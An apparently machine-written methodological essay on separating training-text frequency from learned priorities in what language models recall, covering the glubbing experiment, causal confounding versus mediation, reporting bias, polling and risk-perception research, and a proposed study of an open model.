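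But the third version still prints the faulty table in an appendix. Sivaprasad and colleagues used it to calculate a correlation of −0.02 between people's values of α̂ and GPT-4's, and inferred that people and GPT-4 have different ideals. With samples like these, the correlation means very little. For car washes in a year, for example, GPT-4's α̂ is about 434, because its average and ideal differ by only 0.02 and its sample was 3.34. Comparing the ideals directly suggests much more agreement. For 30 of the 35 quantities in both tables, GPT-4's ideal is on the same side of the average as people's.

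The larger test also does not solve the problem of skew. Its p-value assumes that a model without ideals would land on the ideal side half the time. If the quantities are skewed and their ideals are usually low, a model that tends to give the most common value will land there much more often. The researchers sampled GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.8, which slightly favours common values, and post-training can sharpen a model's answers much further.

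Skew could also help to explain why assistants show a larger effect than their base models. The table gives the share of samples on the ideal side:

| Model | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.539 | 0.607 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.613 | 0.642 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.608 | 0.716 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.726 | 0.777 |

Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the pull towards ideals begins in pretraining and that post-training strengthens it. Their figures fit this conclusion, but they also fit a sharpened preference for the most common value. Testing quantities whose ideals are above the average would help decide between the two explanations, as it did for people.

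The same doubt applies to the paper's medical example. GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, its estimate was on the ideal side of the average it had stated. The reported p-value of 0.003 is again one-sided, though a two-sided test still gives 0.006. The ideal was shorter than the average in 30 of the 35 cases. Recovery times are probably skewed too, since a few patients take far longer than most, so GPT-4 may have given the usual time rather than one shifted toward the ideal.

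In another test, GPT-4 rated short descriptions of things such as teachers, dogs and hospitals. It rated how average each one was, how ideal it was, and how good, paradigmatic or prototypical an example it was. For 39 of 46 descriptions, the combined score for the last three ratings was on the ideal side of the rating for how average the description was. But for six of the eight concepts, the mean combined score was higher than the mean ratings for both average and ideal, so the result may partly reflect GPT-4 giving higher numbers to the example questions in general. Asking how good an example something is also invites a value judgment.

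None of these tests counts mentions in training text. The project's web page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), lists pretraining, human feedback and "ghost-frequency effects" as possible sources of the ideals, and adds that the researchers "separate them only coarsely so far". GPT-4's stated average cannot replace a corpus count, because a quantity's average can differ greatly from the number that appears most often in texts.

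### An invented activity with fixed frequencies

Sivaprasad and colleagues' adaptation of the flubbing experiment provides much stronger evidence. They told GPT-4 about a hobby called glubbing and listed 100 people's hours, each with a grade from A+ to D−. The hours came from a normal distribution with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. The best grades went to high hours in one condition, low hours in another, and hours near the mean in a control condition. They then asked GPT-4 to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours" 100 times in each condition. They repeated the experiment with hours that clustered around 35 and 65.

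This design gives each value the same frequency in every condition, so the term b log f cancels out when researchers compare conditions. They don't need to estimate b, choose a corpus or correct for errors in the counts. GPT-4 may still produce certain numbers more often, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o and the number 42, but a fixed bias can't raise the samples under one grading scheme and lower them under another.

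| Distribution of hours | Best grades | Stated average | Mean sample | Shift towards the ideal (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | High hours | 44.94 | 46.72 | 1.78 |
| One peak | Low hours | 44.99 | 36.50 | 8.49 |
| One peak | Middle hours | 45.01 | 44.95 | – |
| Two peaks | High hours | 44.97 | 47.43 | 2.46 |
| Two peaks | Low hours | 45.03 | 41.26 | 3.77 |
| Two peaks | Middle hours | 44.94 | 44.95 | – |

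GPT-4's stated averages were almost perfect in every condition, so the shifts don't come from misreading the list. In the one-peak conditions, the samples differed significantly from the stated averages both when high hours were ideal (p = 0.003) and when low hours were ideal (p < 0.001).

Bear and colleagues' formula lets us estimate the size of these effects. If value changes by v for each extra hour, multiplying a normal distribution by exp(vx) keeps its shape and moves its mean by vσ², where σ² is the variance, here 225. A shift of 8.49 hours therefore implies that lowering a number of hours by ten multiplies its odds by about 1.46, apart from any difference in frequency. When high hours were ideal, raising the number by ten multiplied its odds by only 1.08. These figures are rough because they assume that value changes evenly with hours.

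The researchers also tried no grades and random grades, and neither changed the distribution significantly (p = 0.51 and 0.52). The result without grades shows that GPT-4's samples don't drift by themselves. Random grades are a weaker control than they may seem, because even if GPT-4 chose only hours with an A+, those hours would be scattered over the whole distribution and their mean would stay near 45. Grading the middle hours best has the same weakness, since a strong preference for the best grades would narrow the samples without moving their mean. Comparing the spread of the samples with the spread of the list would show whether the samples had narrowed.

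Further tests suggest that the direction of the effect is reliable but its size varies. For averages from 45 to 545 hours, all 12 mean samples moved towards the better grades, by 1 to 44 hours. At an average of 445, GPT-4's mean sample moved 44 hours when high values were ideal and only 3 when low values were, whereas at 45 the shift was larger when low values were ideal. In another series, the researchers placed the best grade at eight positions for each of nine averages, and the samples tended to shift towards it. They also found significant shifts in most of the other models they tested, including Claude Opus.

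GPT-4 might have taken "pick a sample" to mean "pick a good example" and simply followed that instruction. To test this, the researchers told it not to choose a higher number when high hours were ideal, or a lower one when low hours were. The shift persisted, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. Asking the model to check its own work didn't remove the shift either. When high hours had the best grades, GPT-4 also judged higher samples more likely to belong to the list.

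The experiment is good evidence that value can affect which option a model produces when frequency can't explain the difference. But the grades were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether models learn such priorities from training. Researchers could test that by training a model on text that mentions several invented problems equally often but describes only some as grave, then asking it to list problems. This test would not settle whether an effect learned from text in this way should itself count as frequency.

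### What models keep in a short summary

Relevance can also affect what a model mentions. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) studied this using summaries of 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words from 13 models. As the limit shrinks, a model should first drop what it treats as least important.

The researchers chose types of document that people seldom summarise, to make it less likely that models had seen ready-made summaries in training:

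| Documents | Number | Average words | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of randomised medical trials | 200 | 290 | 21 |
| Related-work sections of papers on language processing | 185 | 459 | 14 |
| Discussion sections of astrophysics papers | 106 | 703 | 13 |
| Meeting transcripts | 90 | 10,837 | 10 |

GPT-4o wrote questions that most documents of each type could answer, such as what condition a trial treated. The researchers grouped questions with the same meaning and kept one from each group. Llama 3.1 8B then answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. Another program checked which of these claims each summary supported. If an answer has five claims and the summary supports two, the question scores 0.4. A question that keeps a high score in very short summaries counts as salient.

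For the medical trials, the focus of the study and the condition treated scored well even in ten-word summaries. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Each model's repeated summaries also prioritized information consistently, scoring about 0.80 for the trials and 0.75 for the other documents on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Models from the same family didn't consistently agree with each other more than with models from other families.

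A topic's frequency in the documents did not by itself predict whether models would keep it. Only 40% of the trial abstracts discussed biological markers and 26% discussed adverse effects, but models consistently included both topics in their summaries. The scoring makes it easier for less common topics to do well, because it averages each question only over the documents that answer it. So models tend to mention adverse effects when a trial reports them.

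This prevalence is a share of 200 abstracts, so it is very different from the frequencies in a recall baseline. Adverse effects could be uncommon in these abstracts and still very common in medical text overall. The study is therefore evidence against the rule that models keep whatever a genre mentions most, but it doesn't rule out an effect of training-text frequency.

Importance within a document also differs from priority in free recall. A model summarising a document is given the topics, while a model listing world problems must produce them itself. The document also contains clues to importance, such as a title, a conclusion or a topic's place in the first sentence. Importance also depends on the document's purpose. Adverse effects matter in a report on a new drug because they affect whether doctors should prescribe it. A model might include them in every summary without ever naming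 drug safety among the world's problems.

The researchers asked models to rate the importance of each question, but these ratings did not reflect the priorities in the models' summaries. Those priorities also matched human ratings only weakly. So a model's stated ranking of topics can't replace a test of how it selects them.

Summaries could still help to test for a learned priority if the document covered every item equally. A researcher could write a report with equally long passages on climate change, antibiotic resistance and soil erosion, shuffle their order, and ask a model for a ten-word summary. If antibiotic resistance usually appeared in the summary and also had a positive u in free recall, it would be a better candidate for a learned priority than an item that stood out only in free recall. The researcher would still need to allow for frequency in both tasks, since a familiar phrase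 may be easier both to recall and to keep in a summary.

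## Whether controlling for frequency removes the salience itself

People write more about what they think matters, which weakens the case for subtracting a frequency baseline from recall. Governments commission reports on climate change, newspapers assign reporters to it and charities campaign about it, largely because they consider it a serious problem. A language model learns most of what it knows about climate change from this writing. If the amount of writing leads the model to treat climate change as serious, then the model learned that priority from frequency, and removing the effect of frequency removes the priority too. On this view, a model that had absorbed human priorities perfectly might show no salience beyond the baseline, and researchers would wrongly conclude that it had no priorities.

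Repetition in the training text seems to affect more than a model's choice of words. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied how models internally represent relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, and scored how close each representation was to a simple linear rule. The score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the training text mentions the two names together, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for how often it mentions each name separately. This is only a correlation, and it concerns facts rather than importance.

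### Frequency as confounder, mediator or both

Over-control occurs when a control variable removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains how to avoid it with diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first may directly affect the second. For free recall, the diagram needs at least three variables: how important writers consider an item, the logarithm of how often they mention it, and how readily the model recalls it.

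The total effect of importance is how much recall would rise, on average, if someone raised importance by one unit and let everything that importance influences change as a result. To estimate it, a researcher has to block every non-causal path between importance and recall, and leave open every path through which importance affects recall.

Frequency is a confounder if it affects both importance and recall. After a plane crash, months of coverage increase mentions of aviation safety. Readers then rate the problem as more important, and a model trained on the coverage names it more often. Importance and recall rise together even if neither affects the other, so the researcher should control for frequency. Ambiguous words can have a similar effect by chance. "Star Wars" and "price war" add to the count for "war", and perhaps to its recall, for reasons unrelated to armed conflict. These coincidences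 would average out over thousands of items, but among twenty world problems they could easily favour the more serious ones.

Frequency is a mediator if importance affects frequency and frequency affects recall. For example, writers consider climate change serious, so they write about it more, and the model then names it more often. Controlling for frequency would then remove this effect, which is the one the researcher wants to measure.

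Both causal structures probably hold at once. Coverage of a plane crash raises both mentions of aviation safety and its salience ratings, and the greater salience then leads people to write more about it.

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* presents such a diagram for training text. In it, facts about the world affect which names occur together, which affects the sentences people write, and the model is trained on those sentences. To estimate how much the presence of one exact sentence affects an answer, the researchers controlled for the fact, the sentence pattern and the co-occurrence count. Controlling for the co-occurrence count would have been a mistake if they had wanted the effect of the fact, because the count would then be a mediator. They chose the arrows by discussing the diagram until they agreed, so their estimates depend on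 those arrows being correct.

### One set of correlations, two answers

Suppose that all effects are linear and that every variable is in standard deviations. Importance raises log frequency by 0.8, and log frequency raises recall by 0.6. Importance also has a direct effect of 0.1 on recall, perhaps because some texts describe the item as grave without mentioning it any more often. The total effect of importance is then

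0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58.

The correlation between importance and frequency is 0.8, and the correlation between frequency and recall is 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.68. Controlling for frequency gives

(0.58 − 0.8 × 0.68) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.036/0.36 = 0.10.

Controlling for frequency has removed 83% of the effect of importance. A researcher who saw only the remaining 0.10 might conclude that the model had learned little from writers about what matters, even though the model recalls an item 0.58 standard deviations more readily when writers consider it one standard deviation more important.

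Now reverse one arrow, so that frequency raises importance by 0.8 and everything else stays the same.

| | Frequency as mediator | Frequency as confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of importance and frequency | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of frequency and recall | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Correlation of importance and recall | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Recall on importance, controlling for frequency | 0.10 | 0.10 |
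| True total effect of importance | 0.58 | 0.10 |

The data are identical in both cases, but the adjusted figure is correct in one and far too low in the other. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect*, point out that mediation and confounding are statistically identical in general, and that only conceptual reasoning can distinguish them. Sampling more lists or counting more text therefore won't show which case applies. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* adds that a badly chosen control can leave an estimate more biased than no control.

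Controlling for an imperfect count removes only part of the path through frequency. If the counts in this example had a reliability of 0.8, the adjusted figure would be about 0.30. The extra 0.20 would be a leftover frequency effect that looks like an effect of importance if frequency is a confounder, but an actual effect of importance if frequency is a mediator.

### When the unadjusted figure is wrong too

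The objection might seem to favour leaving frequency out of the analysis altogether. But as Cinelli and colleagues explain, anything that affects both importance and a mediator also confounds the total effect. Suppose that news coverage raises importance by 0.5 and also raises log frequency by 0.3 directly. The other effects are the same as in the mediator case. The unadjusted figure is now

0.58 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.67,

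although the total effect of importance is still 0.58. Controlling for frequency gives 0.10 again. To recover 0.58, the researcher has to control for the coverage itself and leave the rest of frequency alone, which requires a separate measure of coverage.

A factor that affects frequency but is unrelated to importance doesn't bias the average effect, but it can badly distort conclusions about a particular item. Suppose writers consider war no more important than the average problem, but its count is two standard deviations above average because the word has other meanings. If those mentions affect recall like any others, the model will recall war 1.2 standard deviations more readily than average. A researcher who inferred importance from recall, assuming that recall rises by 0.58 standard deviations for each standard deviation of importance, would conclude that writers consider war about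 two standard deviations more important than they do.

The adjusted figure has a weakness of its own. A researcher might accept that 0.10 isn't the total effect and report it as the direct effect, meaning the effect of importance when frequency stays the same. This is correct only if frequency and recall have no hidden common cause. Membership of a much-copied list could be one. Every copy adds to an item's count, and a model that has memorised the list will also name the item for that reason. If membership raises log frequency by 0.3 and recall by 0.2, and has nothing to do with importance, the adjusted figure becomes

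0.10 − (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.8²) = −0.03.

Importance seems to make the model slightly less likely to name an item, although its direct effect is positive. Among items with the same count, the mentions of less important ones must come from something else. Here that is often the list, which also helps the model recall them.

Cinelli and colleagues describe a famous case of the same error. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight the reverse is true. When a non-smoker's baby is small, the cause is more likely to be something like a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking, so the reversal doesn't mean that smoking protects small babies.

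Researchers who can't measure a hidden cause can still calculate how strong it would have to be to reduce an adjusted figure to zero. In this example, effects of about 0.21 on both frequency and recall would reduce a figure of 0.10 to zero. Effects that small are easy to imagine, so finding no direct effect is weak evidence that none exists.

### The perfect base model

For a base model, the objection has an exact limiting case. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, writes the average penalty in training as

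H + KL(p‖m).

Here p is how often each token follows each context in the corpus, and m is the probability the model gives that token in that context. The entropy H measures how unpredictable the corpus's next tokens are, and training can't change it. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between p and m, and it is zero only if they are equal for every token in every context. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) derives the same sum for whole sequences, so the argument also covers complete lists.

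A base model that reached this minimum would satisfy

log [P(i | q) / P(j | q)] = log [C(q followed by i) / C(q followed by j)]

for any two items i and j that follow a prompt q in the corpus. In the Plackett–Luce model, this is a frequency slope of 1 with u at zero for every item. Suppose the corpus contains "the gravest threat to humanity is" 1,000 times, and "nuclear war" comes next in 400 of them. The model would name nuclear war 40% of the time, and the continuation baseline would predict exactly that. The residual is zero by construction. Yet most of those 400 sentences presumably state what their writers consider gravest, and the baseline subtracts all of them.

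The same model might also have a learned priority. If it continued sentences about how governments should spend money as the corpus does, it would favour nuclear disarmament whenever writers did. The priority would then show in behaviour other than listing, but an equally strict baseline for that behaviour would leave no residual either.

No real model reaches this limit. Thrampoulidis shows that a model with finite weights can't give a probability of exactly zero to tokens that never follow a context. Kim and colleagues also consider the baseline, the corpus's full conditional distribution, infeasible to estimate directly. Still, the limit implies that in a base model, a residual from a strict baseline measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the text, apart from errors in the baseline itself. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of over 250 studies,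 describes many weaknesses of base models as learned patterns that the models apply too widely or too narrowly. For example, a model might list climate change among a small town's problems because so many lists of global problems include it. Climate change would then have a positive u for the town prompt, but probably not because the model had learned that the town should worry about it.

In an assistant, a residual against pretraining text can also come from post-training. The strict baseline is useful here because a researcher looking for effects of post-training wants to remove everything the model learned from the corpus, including writers' views of what is important. The researcher should also subtract the base model's residual, since it may persist in the assistant.

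A perfect fit also does not determine how a model answers prompts that never occur in the corpus, which include most requests for lists. Thrampoulidis notes that many sets of weights can minimise the penalty equally well and that the training algorithm influences which set the model learns. Two models could therefore match the corpus equally closely and still answer a new prompt with different lists. A learned priority could influence such answers, but there is no exact count to compare them with.

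A stricter frequency baseline therefore protects better against confounding but also removes more of what writers think. For example, counting what follows "the biggest problem facing the world is" is close to polling writers, so controlling for those counts would largely control for their opinions too.

### How well mentions record importance

The objection depends on frequency being a good record of what people consider important. Plenty of evidence shows that it isn't a good record of the world. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared word counts from about a trillion words of web text with what is known about real events, and called the discrepancy reporting bias. Murder is far rarer than breathing, but "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

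They could measure the distortion more precisely for traffic accidents, using figures for the United States in 2006. The last column here divides their mention counts by their crash counts. The text wasn't limited to that country or year, so these ratios are useful only for comparing rows.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of crashes | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
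| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Plane crashes had more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crashed over 1,000 times as often.

Gordon and Van Durme's main explanation is that people leave out what their readers already expect, such as that a man has two legs. So something very important can go unmentioned. "Eyes" and "eye" appeared about 75 times as often as "liver" in phrases such as "my liver", although people can live without sight but not without a liver. The same could be true of world problems. A disease that kills a similar number of people every year may get less coverage than a new one that kills far fewer.

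But the objection is about how much people care about things, and these comparisons only cover how common things are. Gordon and Van Durme partly support the objection by proposing that people report more about what they value, even when it is unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire mention the people killed and the homes destroyed, but seldom the chipmunks. A plane crash may attract so much writing partly because it can kill hundreds of people at once. They also suggest that the bias varies by genre, so a corpus with more sports pages will make sport look more important.

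How often something appears in training text therefore depends partly on its importance and partly on novelty, genre and ambiguity. This is a good reason not to read a model's priorities directly from its unadjusted recall. But it doesn't justify subtracting the whole frequency effect, because that would also remove the part due to importance.

### Splitting frequency with an outside measure

A measure of importance that doesn't come from the corpus can separate these parts. Gordon and Van Durme suggest something similar for estimating how common things really are, which is to combine text counts with ratings from online workers. For recall, the researcher would collect ratings of how important each problem is and fit log frequency to them. If F is log frequency and V the rating, the mediator example gives

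F = 0.8V + r,

where r is the part of log frequency that importance doesn't predict. Recall was 0.1V + 0.6F, so substituting for F gives

0.1V + 0.6(0.8V + r) = 0.58V + 0.6r.

The researcher can now control for r and keep the total effect of importance. Residualising importance on frequency does the reverse and assigns the whole overlap to frequency.

In this invented example, zero is the average for all the problems in the study:

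| Item | Importance (V) | Log frequency (F) | Part of F due to importance | Remainder (r) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| War | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| Antibiotic resistance | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −1.3 | −0.20 |

The model recalls war most readily, but subtracting 0.6r leaves 0.87 for climate change and 0.58 for both war and antibiotic resistance, which matches the ratings. A full frequency control, which subtracts 0.6F, would leave 0.15 for climate change and 0.10 for the other two. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.29 to 0.05, and sampling error or a missing synonym could easily hide a gap that small.

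The split assigns the whole overlap between frequency and the ratings to importance, so it depends on the assumption that importance came first. If news coverage raised both, the coefficient on V would be 0.67 again. A measure that coverage can't change, such as the number of deaths a problem causes, reduces this risk. But it measures harm, which can differ widely from what writers believed, as it does for plane crashes. Errors in the ratings have the opposite effect. With a reliability of 0.7, the coefficient would fall from 0.58 to about 0.41, and some of the frequency due to importance would end up in r. Using two very different measures, such as ratings and deaths, would show how much the result depends on the choice of measure.

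### Choosing the figure for the question

Researchers can report both the adjusted and unadjusted figures, since each is suited to a different question. They need the total effect if they want to know whether writers' priorities influence the model by any route. The objection is right in that case, and a full frequency control is a mistake. The best available remedy is an outside measure of importance, combined where possible with a control for news coverage. If researchers want to know whether those priorities influence the model other than through the number of mentions, they need the direct effect. Over-control is then no longer a problem, because they mean to exclude that path, but a hidden common cause is still a problem.

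None of this shows that the model treats an item as important. The objection assumes that frequent mention teaches a model a priority, but frequent mention might only teach it to write certain words. In the example, log frequency raises recall by 0.6. That effect could come entirely from a habit of wording or mostly from a learned priority, and the lists would be the same either way. So the objection shows only that a frequency control could remove a learned priority if the model has one.

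Researchers could test the assumption directly by inventing several problems, describing them all as equally serious, and varying only how often the training text mentions them, from perhaps 100 times to 10,000. Training models for this is expensive but feasible. Kim and colleagues trained three models, each on 70 billion tokens, for every selection of documents they compared.

The trained model would then list the problems and, separately, divide a budget between them. If it named the frequent ones first but gave them no extra money, repetition would have affected only its wording, and controlling for frequency would remove nothing of interest. If it also gave them more money, repetition alone would have taught it to prioritize them. The model might also give a problem more money just because its name is familiar, so the budget task should also be run with descriptions in place of names.

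## Reading priorities from recalled values, risks and important problems

Pollsters have used a free-recall prompt about important problems since 1939. Gallup's *What "Most Important Problem" Says About Election* describes how the company asks Americans to name the most important issue facing the country, without suggesting answers. War was the top answer in March 1948, race relations in September 1963, Vietnam in October 1968 and inflation throughout 1979. Many political scientists took such answers as a measure of what people consider important. Later research found that the answers also measure several other things, most of which could affect a language model's lists too.

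### Important problems

News coverage plausibly influences the answers. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* argued in 1972 that readers learn how important an issue is from the amount of information in a story and the story's position. A corpus count reflects the amount but ignores position. It counts "antibiotic resistance" once whether the phrase appears in a headline or in the last line of a long report, though the headline is a stronger sign that the writer thinks the issue matters. Researchers could count mentions in titles and opening sentences separately and test whether those counts predict recall better than total mentions do.

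News coverage doesn't necessarily reflect how serious a problem is. In *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s*, Funkhouser (1973) concluded that issues prominent in the news did not always deserve attention when they got it. His *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973) compared coverage with public opinion and with the underlying realities. According to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, press attention and public concern matched substantially.

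A study of a language model could compare the same three things: what the corpus mentions, what the model lists, and how serious each problem is by some outside measure. If the lists followed the mentions even where those differed from the outside measure, they would reflect the training text more than the seriousness of the problems. That result would not show whether the model had learned a priority from the text or only a habit of wording.

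Wlezien (2003) argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* that the polling question confuses how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it is, meaning how far the situation is from what they want. In his account, each person names the issue with the highest product of the two. Suppose a voter gives national security an importance of 9 and the economy an importance of 6. In peacetime, security scores 1 as a problem and the economy scores 3, so the products are 9 and 18 and the voter names the economy. If a foreign threat raises the problem score for security to 4 while the economy stays the same, the product for security becomes 36 and the voter names security instead, even though neither issue's importance to the voter has changed.

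Wlezien tested this on American polls from 1973 to 2000. He measured economic trouble with an index of leading economic indicators, and foreign trouble with the percentage of people who disliked Russia minus the percentage who liked it. Together, the two measures explained 73% of the variance over time in economic answers, just under 60% in foreign-policy answers and 68% in all other answers. Neither measure has anything to do with problems such as crime or schools, but when the economy got worse, more people named it, which left fewer to name anything else.

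Changes in importance could account for at most the unexplained 27% to 40%, which also includes sampling error and any trouble that the two measures missed. This unexplained share resembles residual salience, so Wlezien tested whether it behaved like importance. If defence had become more important to the public, politicians should have followed public opinion on defence spending more closely, and opinion should have responded more to changes in spending. In data from 1973 to 1994, the result for the public's response was opposite to the expected direction, though not significant. The result for politicians was in the expected direction, with a one-sided p-value of 0.07. With about 20 yearly observations, the test could easily have missed a real effect, but its results give little reason to treat the unexplained share as importance.

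A positive u, the residual salience of an item, sets an upper limit on how much of the item's recall a learned priority could explain. It counts as a learned priority only if it also predicts some other behaviour. A low u doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives the item low priority. A model might leave polio out of a list of current problems because vaccination has nearly eliminated it, and still recommend spending heavily to stop it from returning.

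Rewording the question may not help much. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that people gave very similar answers when asked for the most important "issue" and the most important "problem". Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, noted that respondents may read such a question as asking for the issue that matters most to them or the one they think is at the top of the national agenda. In the 2005 British campaign, many people with little relevant knowledge named the issues that were prominent at the time. A language model could likewise list what people usually call important, which would match its training text well but would be weak evidence of its own priorities.

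### Risks

Lists of risks are easier to check because death statistics provide an outside measure, which differs sharply from news coverage. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compares leading causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their media coverage. Heart disease accounts for 29% of the deaths in this comparison and cancer for 27%, but homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people that year. A model that listed dangers in proportion to such coverage would rank terrorism far too high.

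Psychologists have long suspected that coverage distorts people's judgments in this way. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how many people die from various causes each year. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, which corresponds to a frequency slope below 1. Among equally common causes, they overestimated some and underestimated others, which corresponds to differences in u. Telling them to avoid these errors did not help.

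The same study found that a newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although homicides were 23% less frequent, so each homicide got about 12.5 times as much coverage as each suicide. In 1979, two of the study's researchers, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, published a companion study of newspapers. *Charting Death* quotes them as finding about three times as many articles on homicides as on all diseases, although diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people.

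The well-known conclusion that media coverage distorts people's judgments has weaker support than these figures suggest. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the 1978 data from 74 Americans and two replications, with 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. He ranked up to 41 causes of death by actual deaths, media coverage and judged deaths, and rescaled each ranking from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A cause's media rank minus its actual rank measures the distortion in coverage, and its judged rank minus its actual rank measures the distortion in people's judgments.

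Media coverage exaggerated dramatic causes of death in all three datasets. People's judgments reliably exaggerated them only in the original dataset, and the combined data favoured no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes. Pachur's further analyses suggest that people draw more on deaths among people they know than on the media. Media effects could still exist, because ranks can miss smaller distortions and the replications come from other countries and later decades. But the replications show that people can see very unbalanced coverage without ranking causes of death in the same order.

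A language model has no acquaintances to recall, but its training text includes mortality tables as well as crime reports, so the risks it recalls first could also differ from those most covered in the news. This invented example applies Pachur's ranks to a model asked for the main causes of death. "Mentions" is each cause's rank by frequency in the training corpus.

| Cause | Deaths | Mentions | Recall | Mentions − deaths | Recall − deaths | Recall − mentions |
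|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Diabetes | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Suicide | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Homicide | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Tornadoes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model names heart disease and diabetes more readily than their number of mentions predicts, possibly just because it has learned the death rates. Researchers can test this explanation by asking the same model to estimate yearly deaths from each risk and adding the estimates to the recall model. If diabetes still has a positive residual u, learned death rates don't fully explain why the model names it so readily.

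One of Pachur's replications also had a problem with surface forms. Its researchers counted mentions of causes of death in German newspapers but left out four causes, including firearm accidents and collisions between cars and trains, because reporters might describe them in too many ways. A corpus count for a recall study would miss many of those descriptions too.

### Values

Values such as honesty, kindness and freedom have no measure of importance comparable to a death toll. Surveys can measure how many people endorse each value, but not how important it is. Word counts are also harder to interpret for values, because "respect" often appears in "with respect to", "honest" in "to be honest", and "freedom" in the statistical term "degrees of freedom". Reading a sample of matches is therefore even more important for values than for world problems.

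Many values also have near-synonyms. Suppose a model opens 20% of its lists with kindness, 12% with honesty, 10% with integrity and 8% with truthfulness. Kindness comes first if the researcher counts each word separately, but honesty comes first, with 30%, if the researcher counts the last three as one value.

Merging synonyms can even create a positive u where no residual exists. Let each of three synonyms have a count of f, and suppose that each competes separately for a place in the list. Their combined weight is 3f^b. A researcher who adds up the counts before calculating the baseline expects a weight of (3f)^b. The difference between the logarithms is

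log(3f^b) − log((3f)^b) = (1 − b) log 3.

With a frequency slope b of 0.5, this comes to 0.55, so the value would seem about 1.7 times as salient as its counts predict just because it has three common names. The error disappears when b is 1. Researchers can calculate the baseline both by adding the counts first and by adding the separate weights. The correct figure probably lies between the two results, since Nishida and colleagues found that mentions of a person under one name also help a model answer questions that use another.

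The ambiguity that Johns described in polls is worse for values, because "List the most important values" doesn't specify whose. An assistant might list the values people usually endorse, or those its developer trained it to claim. Developers often say they want assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. Post-training text may repeat that phrase, so a model that lists honesty second, after helpfulness, could be reproducing it. Asking separately for "your values" and "the values most people hold" would show whether honesty is salient only in self-description. To find out whether the model prioritizes honesty, a researcher would need to see what it does when honesty conflicts with something else, such as when a user asks for praise of a poor essay.

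### A study of an open model

Researchers have used parts of the frequency method on facts, foods and personal names, but applying the whole method to the values, risks or problems a model recalls is still only a proposal.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a useful method for the counting in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They tested an early OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents in Dolma v1.7, the model's training corpus, that mention both parts of it, such as France and Paris. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model answered correctly.

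That correlation is weaker evidence about individual facts than it seems. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the probabilities must be averages over groups of facts. The researchers also used a frequency threshold to predict whether each answer would be correct, and their predictions were 82% accurate in English. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done almost as well. Liu and colleagues also found that, because some facts are common in English text, the model knew them even though they are rare in other languages. A count for "climate change" could likewise miss some of the influence of its translations.

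For world problems, a researcher could test OLMo 2 32B at three stages: the end of the main pretraining stage, the finished base model and the assistant. Frequency counts can come from infini-gram's index of OLMo Mix 1124. The researcher should fix a list of perhaps 60 problems before sampling anything. If the natural logarithms of the counts have a standard deviation of 2 and recall scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for the frequency slope is about ±0.13 with 60 problems and about ±0.38 with ten.

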